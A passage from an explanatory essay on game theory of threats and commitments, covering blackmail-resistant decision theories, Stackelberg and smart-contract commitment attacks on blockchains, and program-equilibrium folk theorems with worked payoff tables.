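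He also objected that the theory is incomplete. It requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition. The theory's defenders need some other way to work out what would follow, and they list this as an open problem.

Schwarz's own suggestion for resisting blackmail is to change what the agent cares about. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be punished than give in, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. With the payoffs of the running example, an agent that counts conceding as an extra loss of 2 will refuse any threat with a punishment probability below 0.6. If the extra loss is more than 6, it will refuse even when punishment is certain. This may be the most practical proposal for someone writing a program, since it requires no theory of what follows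 from a false supposition. However, it produces the same refusals, so it has the same problem with a threatener that punishes regardless.

### Threateners that never looked

All the arguments for refusing rely on the threatener responding to what the target would do, so they don't apply to a committed threatener, which acts the same way regardless.

Wei Dai posed the difficulty as a puzzle. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve, because boulders can't be deterred. You would also swerve for an animal too dumb to think about how you would react. But if it is sensible to give way to anything that can't model you, threateners have a reason to appear unable to model their targets, or to avoid modelling them at all. A company can do something similar by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate.

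The usual reply is that drivers should swerve for a natural boulder but not for a person who has made himself into one. A natural boulder would have rolled down the hill whatever drivers do, so swerving doesn't bring more of them. Someone who turns himself into a boulder because he expects drivers to swerve is making a threat, and so is someone who sends a representative with no discretion. Both stand to gain, and neither would have bothered if drivers were known not to swerve.

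This distinction is reasonable, but a program may not be able to make it. A committed threatener's code is the same whether its owner wrote it with no thought of the target or wrote it because targets concede. The discerning target's test can't tell these two cases apart, so the target concedes in both.

Let r be the share of committed threateners whose owners are strategic, meaning that they would not submit such code if they knew that targets refuse. If the target can't tell these threateners from the others, its best policy depends on r. A target that concedes loses 4 to every committed threatener. If targets are known to refuse, the strategic owners stay away and the target loses an average of 5 to each of the others, or 5(1 − r) per committed threatener it would otherwise have met. Refusing is therefore better if r is above 0.2. If punishment is certain, the loss is 10(1 − r), and refusing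 is better only if r is above 0.6.

Soares relies on a version of this argument in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, an essay about whether humans could bargain with a superintelligent AI or threaten it. He accepts that the kind of agent he favours would give in to humans foolish enough to carry out a threat for nothing, if giving in wouldn't encourage anyone else it might meet to exploit it. But he expects that others would disable parts of their own minds and hide the traces if they benefited from doing so, so he thinks the agent should refuse. He calls this a "pretty-strong guess". He also argues that people who defend a threat by saying that it might work reveal that they are acting strategically. To be a real stone, they would have to carry out the threat while fully aware that it achieves nothing.

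Reading the code doesn't remove the need for that guess, and a threatener's owner can reason the same way about targets. Each side gains by ignoring the other, provided the other doesn't ignore it too.

### Telling threats from warnings

An unconditional refuser also does badly when it treats a warning as a threat. Parfit's test for a threat is whether carrying it out would be worse for the speaker too. "Pay your mortgage or we will repossess your house" has the form of a threat, but it is a warning, because the bank gets a house it can sell and will repossess whether or not borrowers are known to give in. A borrower who ignores it on principle will lose the house.

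A program that knows the payoffs of the base game can apply Parfit's test by checking whether the other player would lower its own payoff by punishing a refusal, as it would in the running example. If punishing a refusal raised that payoff by 1 instead, a target that would lose 10 by refusing and 4 by conceding should concede. The other player's code alone isn't enough to apply the test, because a bank's program and a committed threatener's program could contain the same instructions.

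Threateners can also change their own payoffs. Suppose the threatener signs a contract to pay 3 to a third party if it fails to punish a refusal. After a refusal, it now loses 2 by punishing and 3 by holding back, so punishing is in its interest. A program that checks only the payoffs at that moment will classify the demand as a warning and concede.

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) proposes a test that covers this case. A threat is "contrived" if the threatened act would not have happened in a world where no threat could be made, even if the threat has since become credible. Nobody would sign the contract above except to put pressure on a target, so the threat is contrived. Elhauge criticises Schelling for instead asking what the threatener would want to do just before making the threat, because the contract may already be in place by then.

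Elhauge's main example is the US Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme funded jointly by the federal government and the states. Congress had threatened to withdraw states' existing funding if they didn't expand the programme. The Court struck down that threat but let Congress withhold the new funding for the expansion from states that refused. On his account, Congress preferred the existing programme to no programme, so it would have kept paying if it had been unable to make threats, and its threat to stop was therefore contrived. Congress would never have offered the new funding without the expansion, so the threat to withhold that funding was a warning. If Congress had thought the existing programme was worse than nothing, the threat to end it would also have been a warning.

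The answer therefore depends on what the other party would have done in a situation that never occurred, and the target's program can't estimate this from the code alone. This makes the mortgage example less clear-cut. Suppose legal costs make repossessing one house a loss for the bank, but it goes ahead anyway so that its other borrowers keep paying. The bank is making a threat if we consider only that house, but acting in its own interest if we consider its whole business, even though the benefit comes entirely from the effect on other borrowers. If the borrower's program refuses to pay because it considers only the one house, the bank will still repossess it.

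## What happens when one side commits first

If one owner submits her program first, the second owner can read it and write a program in response. The first owner can no longer adapt, but the second has to take her program as given, and in the threat game the order of submission decides who wins.

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg modelled a similar situation in 1934, in which a dominant firm commits to a plan before its rival chooses one. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that will leave her best off once the other player, the follower, has observed it and made the best reply. As *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out, the model requires that the leader can't go back on her commitment.

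If the threatener's owner goes first, he can submit the committed threatener, and the target's owner does best to reply with a program that concedes. If the target's owner goes first, she can submit the unconditional refuser, and he does best to leave the target alone.

Going first helps only if the program is stubborn enough.

| Program submitted first | Other side's best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
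| Committed threatener | Concede | (4, −4) |
| Selective threatener | Always refuse | (0, 0) |
| Unconditional refuser | Never punish | (0, 0) |
| Discerning target | Committed threatener | (4, −4) |

The selective threatener and the discerning target both adapt to the code they read, and an owner who moves second can exploit this. For example, if one owner submits the discerning target first, the other has a reason to write a committed threatener.

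Leaders can sometimes do better by randomising. In an example from *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022), the leader's best commitment earns her 2 without randomising and 2.8 with it. Randomising can't help either player in the threat game, because each already gets their highest possible payoff when leading, which is 4 for the threatener and 0 for the target.

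### Committing to a reply to a commitment

A leader can also commit to a rule that assigns one of her strategies to each strategy the follower might choose. The follower knows the rule and picks the strategy that gives him the best result. Game theorists call the outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The rule gives the leader more power, because she can punish the follower for choosing a strategy she doesn't want.

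Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate this with the letters of last resort, in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter that orders retaliation is an ordinary Stackelberg commitment. Retaliating after the strike would save nobody, but an enemy who knows about the order may decide not to strike.

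Now suppose the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter orders retaliation. The prime minister can either order retaliation and bring on the attack, or forbid retaliation and leave Britain undefended. If Britain had committed first, it could have declared that it would order no retaliation if its enemies ordered none, and would otherwise strike pre-emptively. Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment "absolute" if it is irrevocable and can depend in this way on the content of other players' commitments.

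### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

Smart contracts come close to meeting both conditions. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Once deployed, it runs without its creator's control, and anyone can inspect its code. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) works out what happens when players can deploy such contracts before a game.

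The game is drawn as a tree in which each branching point belongs to a player, each branch is a move, and each end point, or leaf, lists the payoffs. Other players care only about which moves a contract still allows, so a player who deploys one is in effect cutting branches at their own branching points. The player must leave at least one branch at each point.

In the threat game, the threatener can punish or do nothing at two points, after a concession and after a refusal. At each point a contract can remove either move or neither, which gives three options per point and nine contracts in all. The contract that removes only "do nothing" after a refusal produces a committed threatener with p = 1. The model has no contracts that randomise.

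A game with one contract has the same outcome as a Stackelberg game. With two contracts, the second player sees the first contract before writing his own, but the first contract can read the second and respond to it. This produces the reverse Stackelberg outcome.

The number of possible contracts grows quickly. The target's contract can remove conceding, refusing or neither. If the threatener goes first, its contract has to specify a reply to each of these three options, which gives 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 possible contracts. If the target goes first, its contract has to specify one of the three options for each of the threatener's nine contracts, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683.

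Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a way to avoid checking them all. Their algorithm starts at the leaves and works up the tree, keeping a set of the outcomes that the first committer can force. Landis and Schwartzbach simplified it for two players:

- At a leaf, the set contains just that leaf.
- At the leader's branching point, she can take any branch, so the sets from the branches are combined into one. She can also force any other leaf below that point if the follower likes it better than some leaf in the combined set, because she can threaten him with the worse one unless his contract helps her reach the better one.
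- At the follower's branching point, a leaf from one branch stays in the set only if the other branch's set contains a leaf that is worse for him. The leader promises the first leaf and threatens the second.

In Landis and Schwartzbach's simplest example, the follower has a coin and can give it to the leader or keep it. If he keeps it, the leader can do nothing or trigger nuclear annihilation. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are (1, 0) if the follower gives up the coin and (0, 1) if he keeps it and the leader does nothing. Annihilation is infinitely bad for both. Without commitments, the follower keeps the coin, because the leader wouldn't trigger annihilation over it.

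With a contract, the leader can force either leaf at her own branching point, so the set of outcomes she can force there contains (0, 1) and annihilation. The other branch contains only (1, 0). At the follower's branching point, she can force (1, 0) by threatening him with annihilation, and she can force (0, 1) because he prefers it to (1, 0). She can't force annihilation, because she has nothing worse to threaten him with. Of the two peaceful outcomes, she chooses (1, 0), which gives her the coin.

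The same steps give the following sets for the threat game.

| | Threatener commits first | Target commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Set after a concession | (4, −4), (2, −14) | (4, −4) |
| Set after a refusal | (0, 0), (−2, −10) | (0, 0) |
| Set for the whole game | (4, −4), (0, 0), (−2, −10) | (4, −4), (0, 0), (2, −14) |
| Leader's choice | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |

When the threatener commits first, it controls the choices at the lower branching points, so it can force any leaf there. At the top, (4, −4) stays in the set because being punished for refusing would leave the target worse off, at −10. The outcome (2, −14) is removed because no other outcome is worse for the target.

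When the target leads, the threatener is the follower and moves at the lower decision points. It prefers not to punish in either case, and the target cannot make punishment the better option there, so each set contains a single leaf. At the top, the target can concede or refuse, and it refuses. It could also force (2, −14) by refusing unless the threatener's contract punishes a concession, but it has no reason to.

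*Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, a post about this research, illustrates the second case with a story. Boris wants Alice's sandwich and plans to program a doomsday machine to go off unless she hands it over. Before he does, Alice tells him that her computer will lock up the sandwich if he tries. Boris has the program ready but doesn't use it.

### One promise and many threats

In *Commitment and Extortion* (2007), Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer study players who commit one after another. They define an extortion as a set of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best available, given the commitments made earlier. They describe the leader as making one promise and a number of threats. A kidnapper, for example, promises to release the hostage if the ransom is paid, and threatens to cut off another toe if it isn't.

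In a two-player game, the leader can write her commitment by starting with the outcome she likes best. She promises to play her part in it if the follower plays his, and to answer any other action with the reply that hurts him most. If no other action would leave him better off than playing his part, she uses this commitment. Otherwise she tries her next-best outcome.

The threatener's best outcome is for the target to concede and go unpunished. If the target refuses, the most harmful reply is to punish, which leaves the target with −10 instead of −4, so the procedure stops immediately and produces a committed threatener. The target's best outcome is to refuse and go unpunished. Refusing is also the reply that hurts the threatener most against each of its other plans. The procedure therefore produces the unconditional refuser, whose promise and threats are all to refuse.

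A player can gain more by committing to replies than by committing to a single action. In one game that Harrenstein and colleagues analyse, a player gets a payoff of 2 without commitments and can't improve on this by committing to a single action. Committing to a random mix of actions brings at most 2.5, and committing to a reply to each of the opponent's actions brings 3.

They also proved that in a two-player game with commitments of this kind, a player never does worse by committing first than by committing second. This isn't true of commitments to a fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to rock first will lose to an opponent who responds with paper.

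With three players, going first can leave a player worse off. In another of their examples, two allies want one outcome and a third player wants a different one. If the ally with the weaker threats commits first, the third player can hold both allies to a payoff of 1. If that ally waits until last and the other ally goes first, the allies get 2 each. *Stackelberg Attacks and Miner Extractable Value*, a page about Landis and Schwartzbach's research grant, says that the first contract always has the advantage. This example shows that the claim is too general.

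A third player can also protect a target. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a game in which the attacker can hurt the target only by passing the move to a bystander, whose self-interested choice is the worst outcome for the target. If the bystander commits before the others, it can declare that it will choose something milder if the attacker makes the threat. The target would then rather defy the attacker, so the threat no longer benefits the attacker. A bystander that commits last can't help, because the target knows in advance that once it has defied the attacker, the bystander will do better by following its own interest.

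### Games that resist commitments

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can commit in turn, whatever the order. The threat game isn't resilient, because its payoffs change from (0, 0) without commitments to (4, −4) if the threatener commits first. A game is trivially resilient if all players prefer the same outcome and already reach it. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that a game that is resilient when a certain number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can.

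Resilience is easy to check when there are two players who see each other's moves. The algorithm runs twice, once with each player as leader, and the total time grows roughly with the number of nodes in the tree times the number of leaves.

Larger games are much harder to solve. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that with three players, some of whom can't see all the moves, finding the equilibrium is NP-complete even if only one player has a contract. Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems. The proof turns a logical circuit into a game. The leader's cuts set each input to true or false, and she gets a good payoff only if the circuit's output is true, so finding her best contract means finding inputs that make the output true, if any exist.

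Each further contract adds a layer to the question. With three, the question is whether the first player has a contract such that, whatever the second player deploys, the third has a contract that works, and so on for longer sequences. With no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder still, even if everyone sees every move. Landis and Schwartzbach showed that checking resilience is difficult in the same way. The designer of a complicated market therefore has no practical general way to rule out an attack, though an attacker may also struggle to find the best one. This difficulty doesn't arise when there is only one threatener and one target.

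Two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, show how much the details matter. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed the first in 2019. In it, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of a file, and both sides put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint. A buyer who disputes a genuine file still pays for it and loses the deposit.

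Suppose the file is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and the deposit is 3. The buyer gains 4 from an honest sale, 1 from a sale with a false dispute, and nothing if the seller doesn't deliver. A seller who commits first can refuse to deliver unless the buyer's contract makes a false dispute, and the buyer does better by complying. But the seller receives the same amount either way, so the attack relies on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that they will harm others when they lose nothing by it. A deposit above 4 would defeat this version of the threat, but in the full contract the seller can also send garbage, and the threat then works whatever the deposit.

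The second contract, by Schwartzbach, is resilient. It uses an arbiter who is right more than half the time, and each side must put down a deposit to fight a dispute. The arbiter might rule against a seller who forced the buyer into a false dispute, so the seller has no reason to try. The arbiter also weakens the seller's threat not to deliver.

### Attacks on auctions and exchanges

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, auctions space in each block of transactions. Users offer tips to the miner who assembles the block, and the highest tips win. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how a bidder who commits first could get space almost free.

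Suppose a block has two places, and three bidders value a place at 4, 7 and 10. Normally the top two each bid just over 4 to shut out the lowest bidder. They gain about 3 and 6, and the miner earns about 8. Now suppose the highest bidder first commits to a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding slightly less, and otherwise bids just over 4. If they comply, the highest bidder gets a place almost free and gains about 10. The other two enter a lottery for the remaining place, with expected gains of 2 and 3.5. Both do better than in the normal auction, and the miner earns almost nothing.

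The leader is organising a conspiracy against the miner. This isn't a threat to the other bidders in the sense used here, because defying the leader only returns them to the normal auction. If the lowest bidder goes first, however, the contract does threaten the others, because it bids just over 7 for a place worth only 4 unless they enter the lottery. That bid would leave the middle bidder with no gain and the top bidder with about 3, so both prefer the lottery, where they can expect 3.5 and 5. The top bidder still does worse than without any contracts, when he would have gained 6.

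The attack fails if valuations are too far apart. If the lowest bidder valued a place at only 2, the middle bidder would gain about 5 in the normal auction and wouldn't give that up for a 50 per cent chance of gaining 7. In a larger auction, the leader can offer free places to the bidders with the highest valuations and make everyone else enter the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach found that when valuations are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works in large auctions if bidders outnumber places by less than 53 per cent.

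But the miner decides what goes into the block, so it can leave out the bidders' contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach conclude on their grant page that the miner in effect moves first, unless the bidders put their contracts on a different blockchain.

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) gives the first move to the seller. It describes an attack on decentralised exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrencies through smart contracts. Several miners act as vendors who could process a user's trade, and competition between them should keep the price down. The first vendor deploys a contract that undercuts any vendor who won't commit to charging even more. The other vendors gain nothing by defying the contract, because the first vendor would give up its own profit to take the customer. If they all comply, the user has no cheaper alternative, and the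 first vendor can charge a monopoly price.

In *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, Landis and Schwartzbach say they don't think anyone can carry out these attacks yet, because the attacks would be so profitable that they would probably already have destroyed some blockchains. Ethereum contracts can't make a tip depend on what another contract contains, and can't easily check whether another contract exists. No program can predict what every other program will do, but a contract could get around this by requiring the other contract's code to match one exact text and checking its hash. The attacks also work only if the victims know about the threat. Landis and Schwartzbach fear that the underlying problem is "unfixable" if blockchains ever acquire the missing features.

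*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that needs fewer of those features. It targets the way Ethereum now adds blocks. Every 12 seconds, one participant proposes a block and a committee votes for it. Voters earn part of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes, so the next proposer can announce in advance that it will include only votes for the previous block. If the voters comply, the next proposer can replace the new block and take the trading profits. The announcement is a real threat because the proposer would lose a fee by leaving votes out.

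Sarenche and colleagues estimated that replacing one block would bring in an extra €170 at October 2024 prices, or 56 per cent more than the usual block reward. The proposer doesn't need to read anyone's code, because votes are visible, but the voters must believe the commitment. More than 90 per cent of participants already run add-on software that could be extended to announce the commitment. A coalition of voters can defeat the simplest version of the attack by refusing together, though an attacker who controls several proposers can prevent this. The suggested remedy is to let the next committee, instead of a single proposer, judge which votes arrived on time.

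Players can also commit first for purposes other than extortion. In *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024), the people who supply an exchange with funds use a "Grim Forker" contract to threaten those who govern it, and who can charge fees, with a rival copy of the exchange. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) considers joint investments, where each player can deposit money and commit to investing if others do. Such contracts can produce outcomes that are better for everyone and that players couldn't sustain without commitments.

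### When only one program is readable

The first mover's advantage depends on whether the second mover can read the first mover's program. One can separate readability from timing by supposing that both owners submit at the same time but only some of the code is readable.

If neither program is readable, the target's program can't distinguish a real threat from an empty one, so it makes the same move against both. A committed threatener therefore wins only the concessions that a program that never punishes would also win, and it loses 1 on average if the target refuses. The threatener's owner has no reason to include a real punishment, and a target's owner who realises this submits a refuser, so the payoffs are (0, 0). The target might still concede out of fear, as in the base game, but only if it expects the threatener to have taken a pointless risk.

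If only the threatener's program is readable, the target's owner can submit code that concedes whenever it reads a sufficient threat. She never does worse with this code than with code that always refuses, because the threatener's program can't read her code, and she does better against a committed threatener. The threatener's owner can expect her to submit this code, so he submits the committed threatener and gets a payoff of 4.

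If only the target's program is readable, the threatener can check whether the target would concede, but the target can't see the threat, so it must either always concede or always refuse. The threatener's owner then does best with a program that threatens only targets that would concede, so the target's owner can safely choose a program that refuses.

| Readable code | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
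| Neither program's | (0, 0) |
| Only the threatener's | (4, −4) |
| Only the target's | (0, 0) |
| Both programs' | (4, −4) if the threatener commits first, (0, 0) if the target does |

The target's owner would therefore do better if her program couldn't read the threatener's code and the threatener's owner knew this. Even a small penalty for reading, such as 0.2 off her payoff, can help her. If the threatener's owner expects her to refuse without reading, he has no reason to make a real threat, and she then has no reason to check for one. This makes (0, 0) an equilibrium again, although she might also concede without checking.

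In games of trust, one player's readability can benefit both. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. In one such game, Alice can walk away from a deal or trust Bob, who can cooperate or cheat. As *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) recounts, this game has an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes trusts Bob and sometimes simulates him first, while Bob sometimes cooperates and sometimes cheats. Some cheating remains because if Bob always cooperated, Alice would stop simulating him, and he could then cheat safely. Bob benefits from being readable, as the threatener does, but Alice also benefits from reading him because he has something to offer her.

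These results also assume that the code a player reads is the code that runs. The difficulties that *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists for this kind of commitment include programs that nobody can fully inspect and programs that their owners can modify after inspection. If the threatener's owner can swap programs after the target has read the first one, the target has learned nothing from reading it, and the outcome is the same as if neither program were readable.

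If both programs are readable and fixed, the order of commitment determines the outcome. If both owners submit at the same time, neither can adapt to the other's choice, and a program committed to threatening may face one that refuses unconditionally.

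## What happens when both sides submit programs at once

If both owners submit their programs at the same time, each has to choose without seeing the other's. The programs then read each other, after the owners can no longer change them. Game theorists usually analyse such games by looking for equilibria, but the threat game has so many of them that finding them barely narrows down what will happen.

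### The folk theorem

Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them on average by each choosing a strategy in the base game, possibly a random one. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce all feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minmax payoff, and no others. Theorists call this result a folk theorem, after a similar one about games that the same players repeat many times. In a repeated game, players who break with the expected behaviour are punished in later rounds, but a program can respond within a single round because it reads the other player's code before acting.

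In the threat game, the minmax payoffs are 0 for the threatener and −10 for the target. Almost any feasible pair of payoffs above those levels can be an equilibrium, even a wasteful one. Suppose the target always concedes and the threatener still punishes it half the time. The average payoffs are (3, −9), and both owners would prefer (4, −4). But if both submit the program below, which follows the pattern of Tennenholtz's proof, neither can gain by switching to another program.

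```
AGREED (other_code):
    if other_code differs from AGREED:
        as threatener: punish whatever the target does
        as target: refuse
    otherwise:
        as threatener: punish a concession with probability 0.5
        as target: concede
```

If the target's owner submits any other program, the threatener's program carries out the punishment no matter what happens, and she gets at most −10 instead of −9. If the threatener's owner submits any other program, the target's program refuses, and he gets at most 0 instead of 3.

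The probability q that the target concedes and the overall probability r that the threatener punishes are enough to describe any outcome of the threat game. The threatener's average payoff is 4q − 2r and the target's is −4q − 10r. The players can produce any combination of q and r, so an equilibrium exists for every combination that gives the threatener at least 0 and the target at least −10.

| Equilibrium outcome | Chance of a concession | Overall chance of punishment | Payoffs |
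|---|---|---|---|
| Full resistance | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Full extortion | 1 | 0 | (4, −4) |
| Extortion with needless punishment | 1 | 0.5 | (3, −9) |
| Both players at their minmax payoffs | 5/12 | 5/6 | (0, −10) |

The proof requires that all programs halt, that they can compare texts exactly, and that both owners submit the same text. The last condition is especially risky here. If one owner adds a stray comment to AGREED, the target refuses, the threatener punishes, and the payoffs are (−2, −10). Programs that simulate each other avoid this problem because they respond to what the other program does rather than to its text. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulating programs can reach any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax levels if they share a source of random numbers. Without a shared source, they can't reach all of these payoffs in some games.

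*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved a more general version for any two-player game with finitely many strategies, including payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. In one of its examples, two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. Players who randomise separately, each fighting with the same probability, can average at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If they could toss a coin together to decide who fights, they would average 5 each.

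Kalai and colleagues replace the coin with a lottery that neither player can rig. Each player submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the players' commitments add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result decides who fights, and it is random as long as either number was. The lottery adds nothing to the threat game, because its players can already produce every mixture of its four outcomes by randomising separately.

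The commitments in this version are also voluntary, so each player can decline to make one and play the base game. This gives the target little protection, because a target's owner who declines to commit can still face a threatener who has committed to punishing her.

Both theorems assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the result to players with private information, who can commit to revealing it under certain conditions.

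### Too many equilibria

Some of these equilibria don't require the programs to read anything. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and always plays the same strategy. Two such equilibria of the threat game matter here. In one, the target always refuses and the threatener never punishes, giving payoffs of (0, 0). In the other, the target always concedes and the threatener would punish any refusal, giving (4, −4). Making the code readable therefore preserves both resistance and extortion, and adds further equilibria of each kind.

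Without programs, we can reasonably discard the extortion equilibrium because the threatener would back down if the target refused. This reasoning no longer applies when a program controls the punishment, because the program's owner has no decision left to make after the target refuses.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that with so many equilibria, players need a great deal of coordination to reach one. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The buyer and seller will probably manage this if they can talk, but are unlikely to otherwise.

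Talking helps less in the threat game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players only need a way to trust each other. A threatener and a target can agree that punishment is a waste. But once they rule out punishment, any gain for one is a loss for the other, and they have no shared reason to prefer one division over another.

### Four pairs of programs

The choice is clearer if each owner has only two programs to choose from. The threatener's owner can submit the committed threatener or the selective one, both with p = 0.5. The target's owner can submit the discerning target or the unconditional refuser.

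| Threatener's program | Discerning target | Unconditional refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | (4, −4) | (−1, −5) |
| Selective | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The committed threatener and the discerning target are in equilibrium. The threatener's owner would lose 4 by switching to the selective program, and the target's owner would lose another 1 on average by switching to the refuser. The selective threatener and the refuser are also in equilibrium. The threatener's owner would lose 1 on average by switching to the committed program, and the target's owner would get 0 either way. She could therefore submit the discerning target up to one time in five without giving the threatener's owner a reason to change his program.

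The other two pairs are unstable. If a selective threatener meets a discerning target, the threatener's owner wishes he had submitted a committed threatener. If a committed threatener meets a refuser, both owners wish they had submitted a different program. The folk theorem rules out this second pair as an equilibrium, because the threatener gets less than 0.

### Weak dominance favours extortion

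One way to choose between the two equilibria is to compare the target's programs. Against a selective threatener, the discerning target and the refuser do equally well. Against a committed threatener, the discerning target loses 4 and the refuser loses 5 on average. The discerning target therefore weakly dominates the refuser, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better.

If the target's owner follows the common rule of never using a weakly dominated strategy, she submits the discerning target. The threatener's owner can predict this, so he submits the committed threatener and gets 4. The target's ability to tell real threats from empty ones makes real threats worth submitting, even though it looked like an advantage for the target.

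*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) gives a reason to take the rule seriously. Glass ran tournaments in which players write their strategies in ordinary language, and a language model reads both texts and decides whether the player holding some money shares it or keeps it all. If every entrant always keeps the money, no single entrant gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But always keeping the money is weakly dominated by a strategy that shares selectively, so an entrant who thinks every strategy in the pool has some chance of turning up would never choose it. Always sharing is also weakly dominated.

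The same reasoning applies to the target's owner. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of meeting a committed threatener, she expects to lose 0.05 with the refuser and 0.04 with the discerning target. The difference is tiny, but the refuser has no advantage elsewhere in the table to offset it.

However, the comparison depends on which programs are in the table. A "sparing" threatener, for example, first checks whether the target's code uses its input. If it doesn't, as with the refuser, the threatener never punishes. If it does, the threatener punishes a refusal with probability 0.5. This threatener is easy to write because it doesn't need to predict anything. Its owner might reason that threatening a program that can't respond is a waste, but that any program that reads threats might give in to one.

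The discerning target does badly against the sparing threatener. It runs the threatener's code on the refuser's text, finds no punishment, and refuses. But the discerning target's own code uses its input, so it has a 0.5 chance of being punished and loses 5 on average. The refuser loses nothing, so the discerning target no longer weakly dominates it once this third threatener is in the table.

Glass points out that someone can always write a strategy that recognises another strategy's exact text and gives it special treatment, so no strategy is weakly dominant against every program that could be submitted. Anyone who claims that a strategy is dominant has to specify a pool of plausible programs, and the owners may disagree about what belongs in it.

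Using dominance to recommend the discerning target has another problem. Dominance compares the target's options while holding the threatener's program fixed, but the main benefit of refusing is that it discourages people from submitting committed threateners. When both owners submit at once, the target's owner can't influence the other owner's choice, but he may have some evidence of what she is like, such as her past programs or public statements.

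In that case the earlier threshold applies, and a reputation for refusing pays if it keeps away more than a fifth of committed threateners.

### Why each side wants to ignore the other

An owner who submits first wins with a stubborn program because the other owner adapts to it. When both submit at once, each owner can still submit a program that ignores the other's code, which works just as well as going first if the other program adapts. For example, the threatener's owner gets 4 if his committed program meets a discerning target, and the target's owner loses nothing if her refuser meets a selective threatener.

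A program that adapts to its opponent lets the other owner set the terms. Each owner, if she expects to face an adaptive program, therefore has a reason to make her own less responsive. If both do, a program committed to its threat faces one that refuses. The threatening program then draws its random number, and half the time it carries out a punishment that neither owner wanted.

The situation resembles Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who watches the other car is easier to intimidate than one who visibly isn't looking, but if neither driver looks, they crash. Similarly, the programs' ability to read each other makes no difference if both owners submit code that doesn't use what it reads.

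Sensible owners can still end up in a clash, even if they foresee the possibility. The more sensible the threatener's owner expects the target's owner to be, the more confident he can be that she has submitted a program that avoids clashes, and the more attractive committing to the threat becomes. A clash is certainly worse for both owners than some outcome they could have agreed on, but that doesn't show that either made a mistake when choosing a program, because each took a risk that might have turned out well.

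A second reply is that an owner should choose a reasonable position, stick to it, and rely on the other side to respond sensibly. The target's owner could decide that refusing is fair and expect threateners to adapt. This works if they do, but she can hardly be certain that they will, since she is deliberately not adapting to them.

Even two very capable reasoners can clash. They might reach the same conclusion if they reasoned in exactly the same way, but two owners can accept the same theory of rational choice and still settle on different programs because they have met different opponents or started from different assumptions. In the threat game, reaching the same conclusion doesn't necessarily help either, since punishment follows if both owners decide to ignore the other side.

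### Best replies to mistaken beliefs

A Nash equilibrium can't describe this kind of clash, because in a Nash equilibrium each program is a best reply to the program it actually meets. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses a weaker concept called subjective equilibrium, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer developed in the 1990s. Each player assigns probabilities to the programs the other might submit. The programs and these beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player's program gives the highest expected payoff according to that player's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

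A clash in the threat game can be a subjective equilibrium even if both owners have fairly moderate beliefs. Suppose the threatener's owner sees a 40 per cent chance of meeting a discerning target and a 60 per cent chance of meeting a refuser. He expects a payoff of 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 from the committed threatener and 0 from the selective threatener, so he submits the committed one.

Suppose, meanwhile, that the target's owner thinks the threatener has a 70 per cent chance of being selective, 20 per cent of being sparing and 10 per cent of being committed. If she submits the refuser, she loses 5 against the committed threatener and nothing against the others, so her expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If she submits any program that uses its input, she loses at least 4 against either the sparing or the committed threatener, so her expected loss is at least 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. She therefore submits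 the refuser, and the payoffs are (−1, −5), the worst in the table for both owners.

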